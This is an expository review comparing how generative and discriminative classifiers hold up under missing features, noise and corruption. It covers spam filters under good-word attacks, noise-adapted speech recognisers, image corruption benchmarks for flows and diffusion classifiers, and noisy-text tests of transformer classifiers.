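A classifier may lose less from missing or corrupted features if it doesn't rely heavily on any one of them. Suppose a filter adds up a score for each word and calls a message spam if the total exceeds 5. Five words in a message add to its score, for a total of 10. If one word scores 6 and the others 1 each, losing the strongest word lowers the total to 4 and the message gets through. If each word scores 2, the filter still catches the message after any two of them are lost.

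Spreading the weight stops helping when most of the words are missing. If three of the five words are missing at random, the filter with equal weights always scores 4 and fails. The filter with one strong word succeeds whenever that word remains, which happens in two cases out of five.

Naive Bayes has some of this protection because, unlike logistic regression, it does not split the weight between two words that always appear together in the training data. If one word is lost and adds nothing to the score, the other still has the right weight in naive Bayes but only half that weight in logistic regression.

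Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, showed that a discriminative classifier can learn to spread its weight too. An ordinary support vector machine minimises max(0, 1 − m) for each training example, where m is the score in favour of the correct class, plus a penalty on large weights. Globerson and Roweis assumed that an opponent would delete the K features that contribute most to m. If s is the sum of those K contributions, the loss becomes

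max(0, 1 − m + s)

A classifier that depends on a few features has a large s, so training pushes it to use more of them.

They compared this classifier with an ordinary linear support vector machine on 12 pairs of handwritten digits, using only 50 training images of each digit. As they randomly deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels, the new classifier's error rose more slowly. It also did better on a public spam dataset, even with no words deleted. On email from one author's mailbox, its advantage disappeared once more than about 20 of the 185 terms were missing.

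Both classifiers were discriminative, so this kind of resilience does not require a model of the input. Globerson and Roweis did need some knowledge of the noise, however, because they chose K using a separate set of examples with the same number of deletions as the test set.

### Spammers who add words

A spammer can also add features by inserting words that are common in legitimate mail. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied this attack on naive Bayes in *Adversarial Classification*. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their data, which came from a linguistics mailing list. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer who knew the filter exactly could add up to 20 words to each message.

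The defence made direct use of the generative model. A spammer changes how spam is distributed and leaves legitimate mail alone, so only p(x|spam) needs correcting. If the spammer turns each original message x into A(x), the probability of seeing an altered message x′ is

p_A(x′|spam) = Σ p(x|spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′

The corrected filter considers every spam message that the spammer might have disguised as the one it received. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the corrected one missed 164.

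These results depend on the filter having unusually detailed information about the spammer's options and costs. The spammer did not know about the correction, so the attack was not adaptive. Dalvi and colleagues also ran several rounds in which the filter and the spammer responded to each other, although the spammer still treated the filter as ordinary naive Bayes. The corrected filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer had added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

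In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a discriminative filter, maximum entropy, which for two classes is logistic regression. They trained both on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, so they differ only in how training sets the weights. When both were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less unaltered spam than naive Bayes.

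It also had more extreme weights. Its most useful word for a spammer supplied 63% of the change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best word list made without access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
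| Helpful words found by sending test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Most helpful words found by sending test messages | 29 | 9 |

Naive Bayes was harder to fool when the spammer could test messages on the filter, but finding the most helpful words took more than 60,000 test messages with either filter. A spammer who couldn't run tests had to guess, for example by choosing words that are much more common in news articles than in spam. Naive Bayes was easier to fool with three of the four word lists made this way. Lowd and Meek note that naive Bayes calculates its weights in a very similar way, so anyone with text like the filter's training data can approximate them.

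Naive Bayes performed better than the maximum-entropy filter under a well-informed attack. When the spammer could add up to 100 words from a list of the 1,000 most helpful ones, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam than before the attack, and the maximum-entropy filter blocked 99.9% less. With a stronger penalty on large weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words to get past the maximum-entropy filter, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

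Retraining removed the difference. Lowd and Meek added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, including spam altered by the attack, and gave them extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much of the altered spam as they had originally blocked of the unaltered spam. But the spammer did not get to search for new words, so the result applies only when filters are retrained faster than the spammer can adapt.

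### Adjusting speech recognisers for noise

Most speech recognisers used Gaussian mixtures until about 2011. Such a recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and describes each frame by numbers derived from the logarithm of the energy in different frequency bands. For each speech sound, a mixture of Gaussians gives the probability of those numbers. A hidden Markov model, which describes how sounds follow one another, combines the probabilities to find the most likely words.

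Engineers could adjust a speech model built from Gaussians for noise without retraining it. Suppose the noise has an energy of 10 in some band. A loud sound with energy 100 rises to 110, which hardly changes its logarithm, but a quiet sound with energy 1 rises to 11. Vector Taylor series approximates this effect with a straight line around each Gaussian, then shifts the Gaussian's mean and changes its variance to match the noisy speech. Another method, maximum likelihood linear regression, needs no formula for the noise. It finds the linear transformation of the Gaussians that makes the new recording most probable, so it can also adapt the model to a speaker's voice.

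Both methods apply the correction from the two-feature example, which added the noise variance. They also made recognisers slower. Most adjustment methods process a recording several times, and some need a lot of speech from the new conditions, which makes them unsuitable for a short voice search. Neural networks are harder to adjust in this way because their parameters have no meaningful interpretation, as Liu and Sim (2014) point out in *On combining DNN and GMM with unsupervised speaker adaptation for robust automatic speech recognition*.

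Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013), in *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, tested whether a discriminative network needed explicit compensation for noise. Their network matched the best published results on Aurora 4 without it. Aurora 4 is a benchmark of newspaper text read aloud, with added noise and different microphones.

*Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) gives detailed results for the same benchmark. The table shows the percentage of words each system got wrong. All three systems learned from the same mixture of clean and noisy speech.

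| System | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Both | Average over 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, no adjustment | 14.3 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 31.3 | 23.6 |
| Gaussian mixtures, adjusted for noise and speaker | 5.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 13.4 |
| Deep network, no adjustment | 5.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 13.4 |

Without adjustment, the generative recogniser was worse than the network in every condition, although its errors grew by a smaller factor. They a little more than doubled between clean speech and the hardest condition, while the network's rose by a factor of 3.6. The adjusted generative system matched the network on average and beat it in the hardest condition. Its errors on clean speech also fell by more than half, so not all of its gain came from handling noise. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analytic study on the Gaussian mixture...*, likewise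 found that networks outperformed Gaussian mixtures at every noise level they tested.

The network's resilience came from its training data. The training recordings contained the same six kinds of noise as the test recordings, including traffic and restaurant sounds, but generally at lower levels. When Yu and colleagues trained the network only on clean speech, its average error rose from 13.4% to 30.6%. They don't report results for a Gaussian-mixture system trained on clean speech and then adjusted for noise. That comparison would have tested the generative approach on noise absent from training, where it should help most.

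Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of missing features. Narrowband recordings, like those from older telephones, lack the higher frequencies, so the researchers set 7 of the network's 29 frequency bands to zero. A network trained only on full recordings got 27.5% of the words wrong on full recordings and 53.5% on narrowband ones. After training on both kinds, it got 28.3% wrong on full recordings and 29.3% on narrowband ones.

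If noisy training data are unavailable, engineers can clean up the sound before it reaches the network. Li, Tsao and Sim (2013), in *An investigation of spectral restoration algorithms...*, compared four ways of doing this on Aurora 2, another noisy speech benchmark. The network learned robust features by itself when trained on varied noisy data, but when only clean training data are available, they recommend restoring the signal by a maximum-likelihood estimate of the clean speech. A discriminative recogniser can therefore benefit from a statistical model of speech and noise, as long as that model is applied before classification.

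## Corruption tests on images

Until about 2020, generative classifiers were too inaccurate on photographs for corruption tests to be informative. The first accurate ones had little or no general advantage over discriminative networks. Classifiers built from text-to-image models did better in 2023, but most of these models had also learned from noisy images, all of them had far more training data than an ordinary ImageNet network, and one worked at very low resolution. Later experiments have tried to separate the effects of these factors.

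### Flows and score-based models

Mackowiak and colleagues tested their normalizing flows on ImageNet-C, using different weights for the classification term and, in one case, that term alone. Both error scores in the table are scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Detection is the probability that the flow gives a random corrupted photograph a higher anomaly score than a random clean one, and guessing would give 50%.

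| Model | Clean accuracy | Errors on corrupted images | Increase in errors | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, weight 1 | 67.3% | 98.5 | 116 | 68% |
| Flow, weight 2 | 71.7% | 92.5 | 119 | 74% |
| Flow, weight 32 | 76.2% | 83.1 | 113 | 56% |
| Flow, classification only | 76.3% | 83.4 | 114 | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 78.2 | 109 | – |

Every flow made more errors than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, and corruption increased each flow's errors more than it increased ResNet-50's. The flows that gave the most weight to describing the images made the most errors.

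The flows gave better warning of corruption than ResNet-50. Their predictions became more uncertain on corrupted images than ResNet-50's did, and they could flag an image whose probability, p(x), was unusually low or high. With a weight of 2, detection was about 95% or better for three kinds of noise, fog and reduced contrast. But it was only 44% for changes in brightness, 43% for frost and 31% for snow, and a user who relied on p(x) would have trusted snowy photographs more than clean ones.

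*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) tested a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. The model classified 95.0% of clean images correctly, close to the 95.4% of a discriminative WideResNet. It also assigned high likelihoods to real images, so it avoided the trade-off that had limited the flows. To compute log p(x|y), the model follows a deterministic equation that gradually transforms the image towards pure noise. Unlike the diffusion classifier described earlier, it does not add random noise to the test image.

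The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10. The last column is estimated from the other two, assuming the averages cover the usual 15 corruptions, three of which are noise.

| Model | All corruptions | Without noise types | Noise types only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 76.2% | 75.7% | about 78% |
| WideResNet | 74.4% | 80.2% | about 51% |
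| ResNeXt trained on mixtures of altered images | 89.1% | 90.5% | about 83% |
| ResNet-50 trained on corruptions chosen to be difficult | 92.2% | 92.5% | about 91% |

The generative classifier was far better than the WideResNet on noise and 4.5 points worse on everything else. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that score-based models learn by removing noise, which could give them an unfair advantage on noisy images. The two discriminative networks trained on altered images did better on every measure. Similar training raised the generative classifier's average to about 83% in a preliminary experiment, still well below theirs. The generative classifier also failed completely under adversarial attack.

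### Text-to-image models as classifiers

Jaini and colleagues tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti on sorting 17 sets of altered images into 16 everyday classes, such as "car" and "dog". Twelve sets apply a distortion, such as noise, blur or rotation, at increasing strength. The other five contain sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures in the style of a painting, and pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear.

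The results were compared with those of 52 discriminative models and two larger systems: CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Ninety people had also classified the images in 85,120 laboratory trials.

The pictures with conflicting cues measure shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have an average shape bias of 96%. Answers that match neither shape nor texture do not count, so a model can have a high shape bias and still be very inaccurate. For example, a model that gave 60 shape answers, 3 texture answers and 1,137 answers that matched neither would have a shape bias of 95%.

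| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |

All three generative classifiers (Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti) had a higher shape bias than any of the discriminative models, but their accuracy on the altered images was less exceptional. Of 58 models ranked by that accuracy, a version of ViT-22B came first with 84%, Imagen sixth and Stable Diffusion tenth. Parti was only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50.

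All three generative models were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They were also poor at generating images of them, such as an upside-down dog. This fits with their poor recognition, because a generative classifier needs a good model of what a rotated dog looks like to recognise one. Imagen also did much worse than people on high-pass filtered images, which keep only fine detail, while Stable Diffusion and Parti did better.

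A good image generator is not necessarily a good classifier. A fourth generator, Muse, classified no better than chance even on undistorted pictures. Jaini and colleagues had it reconstruct each picture under every label and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. When Muse could not draw the requested object, it often produced something very like the original picture, so this method chose the wrong label. They think another way of using Muse to classify might work.

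The ranking shows that models never trained to classify can handle distorted pictures about as well as good discriminative networks. The generative approach may not be the reason, because the models also differ in size, resolution and training data. Such differences can affect scores considerably. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 56%, while one trained with 940 million images scored 68%, almost as much as Stable Diffusion. The three versions of ViT-22B, fine-tuned at resolutions of 224, 384 and 560 pixels, scored 84%, 80% and 64%.

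The wording of the labels had a large effect. With the single prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name, CLIP was 55% accurate. Averaging over 80 prompts raised this to 71%, the same as Imagen with one prompt, but CLIP's shape bias fell from 80% to 57%. Accuracy and shape bias can therefore move in opposite directions within a single model.

### Training on noise

Jaini and colleagues suspected that training on noisy images caused the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline, so a model trained on noisy images should rely more on outlines. Across the models they tested, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a stronger shape bias (correlation 0.59).

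The test of this idea used an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs mixed with noise as in diffusion training, √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where x is the photograph, ε is the noise, and the value of a is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the task was harder, training ran for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
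|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% |
| Trained with noise | 57% | 57% |
| Trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% |

Training with noise gave a discriminative network a shape bias well above that of most other discriminative models, even though the network does not model its input. But the training did not make it meaningfully more accurate on altered images, and adding noise at test time made it much less accurate. So a higher shape bias is not evidence of greater robustness.

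The experiment doesn't settle whether noise training explains the accuracy of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The ResNet-50 had to classify distorted pictures with added noise. A diffusion classifier also adds noise, but it averages over many noise samples and here relied mostly on weak noise. The ResNet-50 was also trained only on ImageNet. A fairer test would train a discriminative network on the same pictures as the diffusion model, with the same noise, and average its predictions over many noisy copies of each test picture.

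Learning to remove noise also can't be the only source of shape bias, because Parti learns by predicting image tokens and still reached a shape bias of 92%. Jaini and colleagues tested two captioning models, which had a stronger shape bias than most discriminative models but a weaker one than the three image generators. A captioning model computes the probability of a text given a picture, so it is discriminative by the definition used here. Training on pictures with captions may therefore account for part of the effect.

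Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, isolated the effect of training with noise on how well a classifier handles noisy images. They trained the same small network twice to recognise women in CelebA portraits, once on clean images and once on images with diffusion noise. They then added noise to the test portraits in 400 steps.

The network trained on clean images fell to chance level within the first quarter of the steps. Under the noise schedule, the input at step 100 is roughly 0.88 · x + 0.48 · ε, so the portrait still has 88% of its original contrast. The noise-trained network's outputs also changed much less from one step to the next. Both networks were discriminative and had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training images.

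Vaeth and colleagues also found a way to rescue the network trained on clean images. A diffusion model first estimated the noise ε̂ and removed it in a single step:

estimated clean image = (noisy image − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

The network then classified the result with high accuracy. The diffusion model was trained on portraits without class labels, so it could not have classified them through Bayes' rule. A model of the input can therefore help with noise as a separate cleaning step, as it did in speech recognition.

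The test conditions favoured the noise-trained network and the diffusion model, however, because both had learned from exactly this kind of noise, and the diffusion model also received the noise level as an input. The results are only weak evidence of how the models would handle blur or fog. Training on noisy images has limits even when the test images are noisy. Thiry and Guth cite a 2017 study by Dodge and Karam, who found that fine-tuning networks on noisy images helped but left them less accurate than people at high noise levels.

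### Low resolution

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, offer a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Imagen shrinks each test image from 224 × 224 to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine texture and leaves broad shapes, much as blurring does.

The tests used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on a large collection of web images. The test images were either shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again, or blurred, and the model was not retrained. The table includes error consistency, which measures how consistently a model and a person get the same images right and wrong. It is 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts and 1 if they agree completely. The figure for people compares them with one another.

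| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

After blurring, the discriminative model OpenCLIP had nearly the same shape bias as Imagen, was slightly more accurate and made errors more like those of people. Blurring also gave an ordinary ResNet-101 a shape bias of 80%, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise.

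OpenCLIP was most accurate on the original test images, so blurring made it more human-like but less accurate. Wolff and colleagues show that this conflict arises partly from how error consistency is measured. A classifier that is always right makes no errors to share with people, so its error consistency approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. They calculate that the highest possible consistency with people is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of only 67%.

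People also saw each image for just 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt further processing. "Human-level" accuracy in these tests therefore means the accuracy people reach after a brief glimpse. Wolff and colleagues argue that people mostly perceive coarse detail in that time, and that blurring gives the model similar information.

Their experiment shows that removing fine detail is enough to produce results like Imagen's, although it doesn't prove that this is what happened in Imagen. The resizing would also help explain why Imagen did so badly on pictures that contain only fine detail, since shrinking them discards much of that detail. Resizing can't explain the shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti in the same way, because they received images at 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels.

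### Changing only the training objective

To find out whether modelling the input matters by itself, researchers need to change the training objective and keep everything else the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with joint energy-based models. Such a model is an ordinary classification network that gives each class y a score f(x, y) for an image x. The scores also define a joint probability:

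p(x, y) = exp(f(x, y)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 over all images and classes. Computing it is infeasible, but it cancels when the model compares classes for a given image. The same scores therefore provide p(y|x), as in any discriminative network, and p(x) up to the constant. Training maximises a mixture of the two:

α · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

Training is purely discriminative at α = 0, while at α = 1 the network learns only p(x) and never uses the labels, so its classifications mean little. Chang Ortega and colleagues rescaled the first term so that both terms had comparable influence, and trained 11 versions of the network across this range of α.

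Shape bias rose steadily with α, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed versions, well above an ordinary ResNet-50. The proposed explanation is that local texture is often enough to predict a label, whereas a model of p(x) must also assign high probability to images that are coherent as a whole. Li, Kumar and Pathak make a similar argument about shortcuts.

These networks do not learn by removing noise, and they all work at the same resolution, so neither denoising nor resolution can explain the increase. This is good evidence that modelling the input independently contributes to shape bias. As further evidence, moving the test images towards higher p(x) before classifying them increased the shape bias of networks with α of 0.3 or more and had almost no effect on the purely discriminative one.

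A larger generative share did not always help. On distorted images, agreement with human errors was highest at intermediate values of α, and it remained below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. An earlier study of how people judge the glossiness of surfaces had found that a generative model matched people better than a discriminative one. When Chang Ortega and colleagues used the same architecture for both, the purely discriminative version matched people better than the purely generative one, and a mixture matched them best. The earlier result was probably due to a difference in architecture.

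Most of these tests measure similarity to people. The experiment therefore helps explain the shape bias of generative classifiers but provides much less evidence about how quickly they lose accuracy.

### Snow, cartoons and sketches

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured that loss directly in *CNS-Bench*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of ImageNet objects and gradually increased one change, such as the amount of snow or the resemblance to a cartoon. Filters removed pictures in which the object was no longer recognisable. The full benchmark covers 14 changes and more than 40 classifiers, but the diffusion classifier was so slow that they tested it only on snow and cartoons, with about 12,000 images.

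This diffusion classifier was trained only on ImageNet, without the web-scale data used for Imagen and Stable Diffusion. On these two changes, its accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for a masked autoencoder. The gap widened as the changes became stronger. This result is contrary to the usual claim that generative classifiers are more robust.

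The masked autoencoder first learns to fill in hidden parts of images and then trains as a discriminative classifier. In the full benchmark, a transformer that had learned from unlabelled images without reconstructing them was even more robust, so the masked autoencoder's smaller loss does not clearly show a benefit from generative pretraining. Dünkel and colleagues also note that the generated images may introduce their own biases.

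*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compares a diffusion classifier with one built from a visual autoregressive model, which generates an image from coarse to fine. The tests used five collections of unusual pictures, including sketches and photographs of objects in unexpected positions. The autoregressive classifier had no noticeable advantage over discriminative models on four of them, but it beat the ResNets on the fifth, ImageNet-A. That comparison puts ResNets at a disadvantage because the creators of ImageNet-A selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

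The diffusion classifier did much better on sketches, beating every discriminative model except one large vision transformer. Both generative classifiers use Bayes' rule, but only the diffusion model learns by removing noise. The result is therefore easier to explain by training on noisy images than by generative classification in general, although the two models also differ in architecture.

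## Corruption tests on text

Text classifiers take little enough compute that researchers can train them from scratch on the same examples, avoiding the differences in training data that complicate the results on photographs. In the most direct comparison of this kind, the only model that applied Bayes' rule lost accuracy sooner than an ordinary discriminative network. The most resilient model was usually a text diffusion model, which had learned to restore hidden words but predicted the label directly.

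### Scarce data and wrong labels

The first comparisons of neural text classifiers tested kinds of robustness other than robustness to corruption. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) used LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry a memory forward. The discriminative network averaged its memory states over the text and predicted the label from the average. The generative network was autoregressive and scored the whole text under each label.

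With the full training sets, the discriminative network was more accurate on all six datasets. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points on news topics to 6.9 points on Yelp reviews with one to five stars. With 5 to 1,000 training examples per class, the generative network usually did better on every dataset except the news topics. Ng and Jordan had found much the same pattern for naive Bayes and logistic regression.

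The generative approach had its largest advantage when the classes arrived one at a time and training could not return to earlier ones. On Wikipedia articles in 14 classes, the discriminative network chose the newest class almost every time and scored 8.3%. A set of separate generative networks, one per class, scored 94.8%, because training a new network leaves the others unchanged. Yogatama and colleagues describe this as robustness to shifts in the data, but they did not corrupt any test inputs.

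Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their model, GenNLI, computes the probability of the second sentence given the first and each possible label. They then fine-tuned it to separate the labels, so it mixes the generative and discriminative approaches. With 100 training examples per class, it beat the pretrained networks BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on four of five datasets. With all the training data, it was less accurate than all three on every dataset.

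Ding and colleagues use "robust" in their title mainly to refer to scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled training data. On a dataset of paraphrases, flipping 30% of the training labels lowered GenNLI's accuracy from 72.9% to 70.0% and RoBERTa's from 87.1% to 76.8%. When half of the labels were flipped, GenNLI overtook RoBERTa, scoring 68.5% to RoBERTa's 66.5%. Ding and colleagues count this as evidence for the generative model.

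But in a task with two classes, flipping a random half of the labels removes all information about the right answer, so neither model could have learned the task from them. GenNLI's lead must have another source. One possible source is that Ding and colleagues chose learning rates by accuracy on the development set and, for this dataset, also reported that accuracy as the result. When they trained GenNLI on one dataset and tested it on another, they found no consistent trend.

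### Five transformers on noisy text

The study by Kasa and colleagues, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, tested classifiers on noisy inputs. It compares five classifiers built from transformers, the networks behind most current language models. One is a discriminative encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs a probability for each label. Two are autoregressive models, a generative one that puts the label before the text and a pseudo-generative one that puts it after. The other two, a masked model and a text diffusion model, are also pseudo-generative and fill in a hidden label. Training always hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for the masked model, and anything from none to all of them for the diffusion model.

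The nine datasets include news stories, film reviews, and tweets that express emotions or hate speech. Seven have between 7,000 and 31,000 training texts that average 22 to 30 tokens. The other two are AG News, with 120,000 short news items, and IMDb, whose film reviews average about 300 tokens.

Kasa and colleagues trained the models on the full datasets, then removed random tokens from the test texts or replaced them with random tokens from the vocabulary. For each model and dataset, they found the lowest noise level at which weighted F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes in proportion to their size) had fallen 10% from its peak. The table gives these noise levels, averaged over the nine datasets, and a higher figure means a slower decline. Thresholds of 5% and 15% gave similar results.

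| Classifier | Dropping, 12 layers | Dropping, 6 layers | Substitution, 12 layers | Substitution, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 34.4% |
| Encoder | 51.1% | 47.8% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 46.7% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Masked model | 34.4% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 32.2% |

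The diffusion model ranks first in three columns, but the encoder beats it in the fourth. The label-first model, the only generative one by the definition used here, declines sooner than the encoder in all four.

The choice of measure is unlikely to explain this. Measuring decline relative to a model's own peak usually favours weaker models, and with full training data the label-first model was less accurate than the encoder on clean text. Kasa and colleagues contrast their result with the finding by Li, Kumar and Pathak that label-first classifiers rely less on shortcuts. The findings are compatible because random noise does not specifically change how reliable shortcuts are.

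### How large the differences are

Every figure in the table, when multiplied by nine, is a multiple of ten, apart from rounding. For example, 54.4% × 9 is about 490%. Kasa and colleagues therefore probably raised the noise in steps of ten percentage points and recorded one level for each of the nine datasets. The next table gives the differences as numbers of steps, totalled over the nine datasets.

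| Comparison | Dropping, 12 layers | Dropping, 6 layers | Substitution, 12 layers | Substitution, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text diffusion minus encoder | +3 | +5 | +3 | −3 |
| Label first minus encoder | −12 | −1 | −3 | −7 |
| Label last minus label first | +8 | +4 | −6 | −8 |
| Text diffusion minus masked model | +18 | +6 | +4 | +2 |

The diffusion model's three-step lead could come from lasting one step longer on three datasets and tying on the other six. A very small difference in F1 loss can produce a one-step gap. If one model has lost 9.9% of its F1 at 50% noise and another has lost 10.1%, the first gets a result of at least 60% and the second a result of 50%. If two equally resilient models differed on three datasets, the same model would come out ahead on all three a quarter of the time. Kasa and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the diffusion model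 and the encoder may well be equally resilient.

The label-first model's deficit of twelve steps is harder to dismiss, because the gap must be at least two steps on some dataset. But with six layers, the deficit under dropping was only one step. The results don't support the claim that generative classifiers decline more slowly, and they suggest the reverse for the larger model.

The models also differed in training. The diffusion model trained on 200,000 batches of 64 texts, or about 1,850 passes through the smallest dataset, while the encoder made 30 passes. Each pass hid different words from the diffusion model, and an encoder trained for longer on texts with missing words might have gained as much. The diffusion model was also larger, with about 160 million parameters to the encoder's 110 million, but enlarging the encoder to match did not change its performance.

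All the noise tests used models trained on the full datasets. With little training data, the 12-layer label-first and diffusion models were more accurate than the encoder on clean text. Kasa and colleagues did not test whether these models were also more robust to noise when training data was scarce, which is when a generative classifier is most useful.

### Learning to restore hidden words

Kasa and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model resists noise because it learned to recover the original words from masked text. This resembles the explanation for diffusion classifiers on images.

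Learning to restore hidden words is not enough by itself to make a model robust to dropping. The masked model learns to do this too, and its training objective is closely related to the diffusion objective, which can be written as a weighted sum of masked-model losses. Yet with 12 layers, the masked model declined earliest of all the models under dropping, 18 steps before the diffusion model.

The amount of text hidden during training may matter. The masked model always trained with 15% of the tokens hidden, so a text with half of its words missing was unlike anything in its training, whereas the diffusion model had trained on many such texts. But this does not explain why the gap under dropping was 18 steps with 12 layers and only 6 steps with 6 layers, since the masking rates were the same at both sizes.

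The diffusion model trained on texts with hidden words but never on texts with wrong ones, so its lead over the encoder should be smaller under substitution than under dropping. This happened with 6 layers, where the diffusion model led by five steps under dropping but trailed by three under substitution. With 12 layers, it led by three steps under both.

A better test would train the same diffusion model on wrong words. Kasa and colleagues tried a version that used random words instead of blanks, but it performed slightly worse, and they do not report how it handled noise. In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on LLaDA, a pretrained text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They hid 30% of the tokens in 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced some of the visible tokens with random ones and measured how often the model restored the hidden tokens.

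When half of the visible tokens were wrong, LLaDA restored about 12% of the hidden ones. Two versions trained a little further on noisy text, one with random wrong tokens and the other with tokens blurred by Gaussian noise, restored 23% to 30%. A third version, with the same amount of further training but ordinary masking, did no better than the original LLaDA.

When 10% of a text's tokens were replaced with random ones, LLaDA recovered 13% of the originals, while the two versions trained on noisy text recovered 64% and 71%. Training a model to fill in blanks therefore does little to prepare it to correct wrong words. This experiment measured word prediction, not classification, but it is good evidence that resilience depends on the kind of noise used in training.

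### Where the label goes

The two autoregressive models differ only in the position of the label. Placing it last worked better under dropping, and placing it first worked better under substitution. This reversal occurred at both model sizes, with gaps of four to eight steps, so it is more convincing than the diffusion model's small lead.

Kasa and colleagues explain the weakness of the label-last model under substitution by its context. It has to predict the label from a text full of random words. The label-first model starts from a clean label and scores the text as a whole, which gives it more room to discount the random words. For two labels A and B, it compares

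log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = Σ [ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, A) − log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, B) ]

A random word doesn't affect the classification if the model gives it the same probability under both labels, but probability estimates for rare words are unreliable. If the model gives "trombone" a probability of one in a million under label A and one in three million under label B, the word favours A by a factor of three, as much as an informative word might.

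The explanation is also incomplete, because the label-first model predicts each word from the earlier ones, including the random ones. The encoder predicts the label from only the corrupted text, yet it resisted substitution better than the label-first model at both sizes. The label-last model's problem may have more to do with processing text from left to right. It processes each word without the later words that would show that word to be out of place, while the encoder can use the context on both sides.

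All five models tolerated dropped words better than substituted ones. Kasa and colleagues point out that a random word is less probable, given the preceding text, than the real word that follows a gap. This can directly affect only the label-first model, since the others do not score the text when they classify it. A simpler explanation for all five is that replacing 30% of the words removes as many real words as dropping 30%, and also adds misleading ones.

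Neither test corrected the generative model for known noise, which is where its main theoretical advantage lies. With dropped words, the correction would have been difficult because nothing marked the gaps. With substitution, it is easier. If a share r of the words is random and the vocabulary has V words, the probability of each observed word becomes

(1 − r) · p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, y) + r / V

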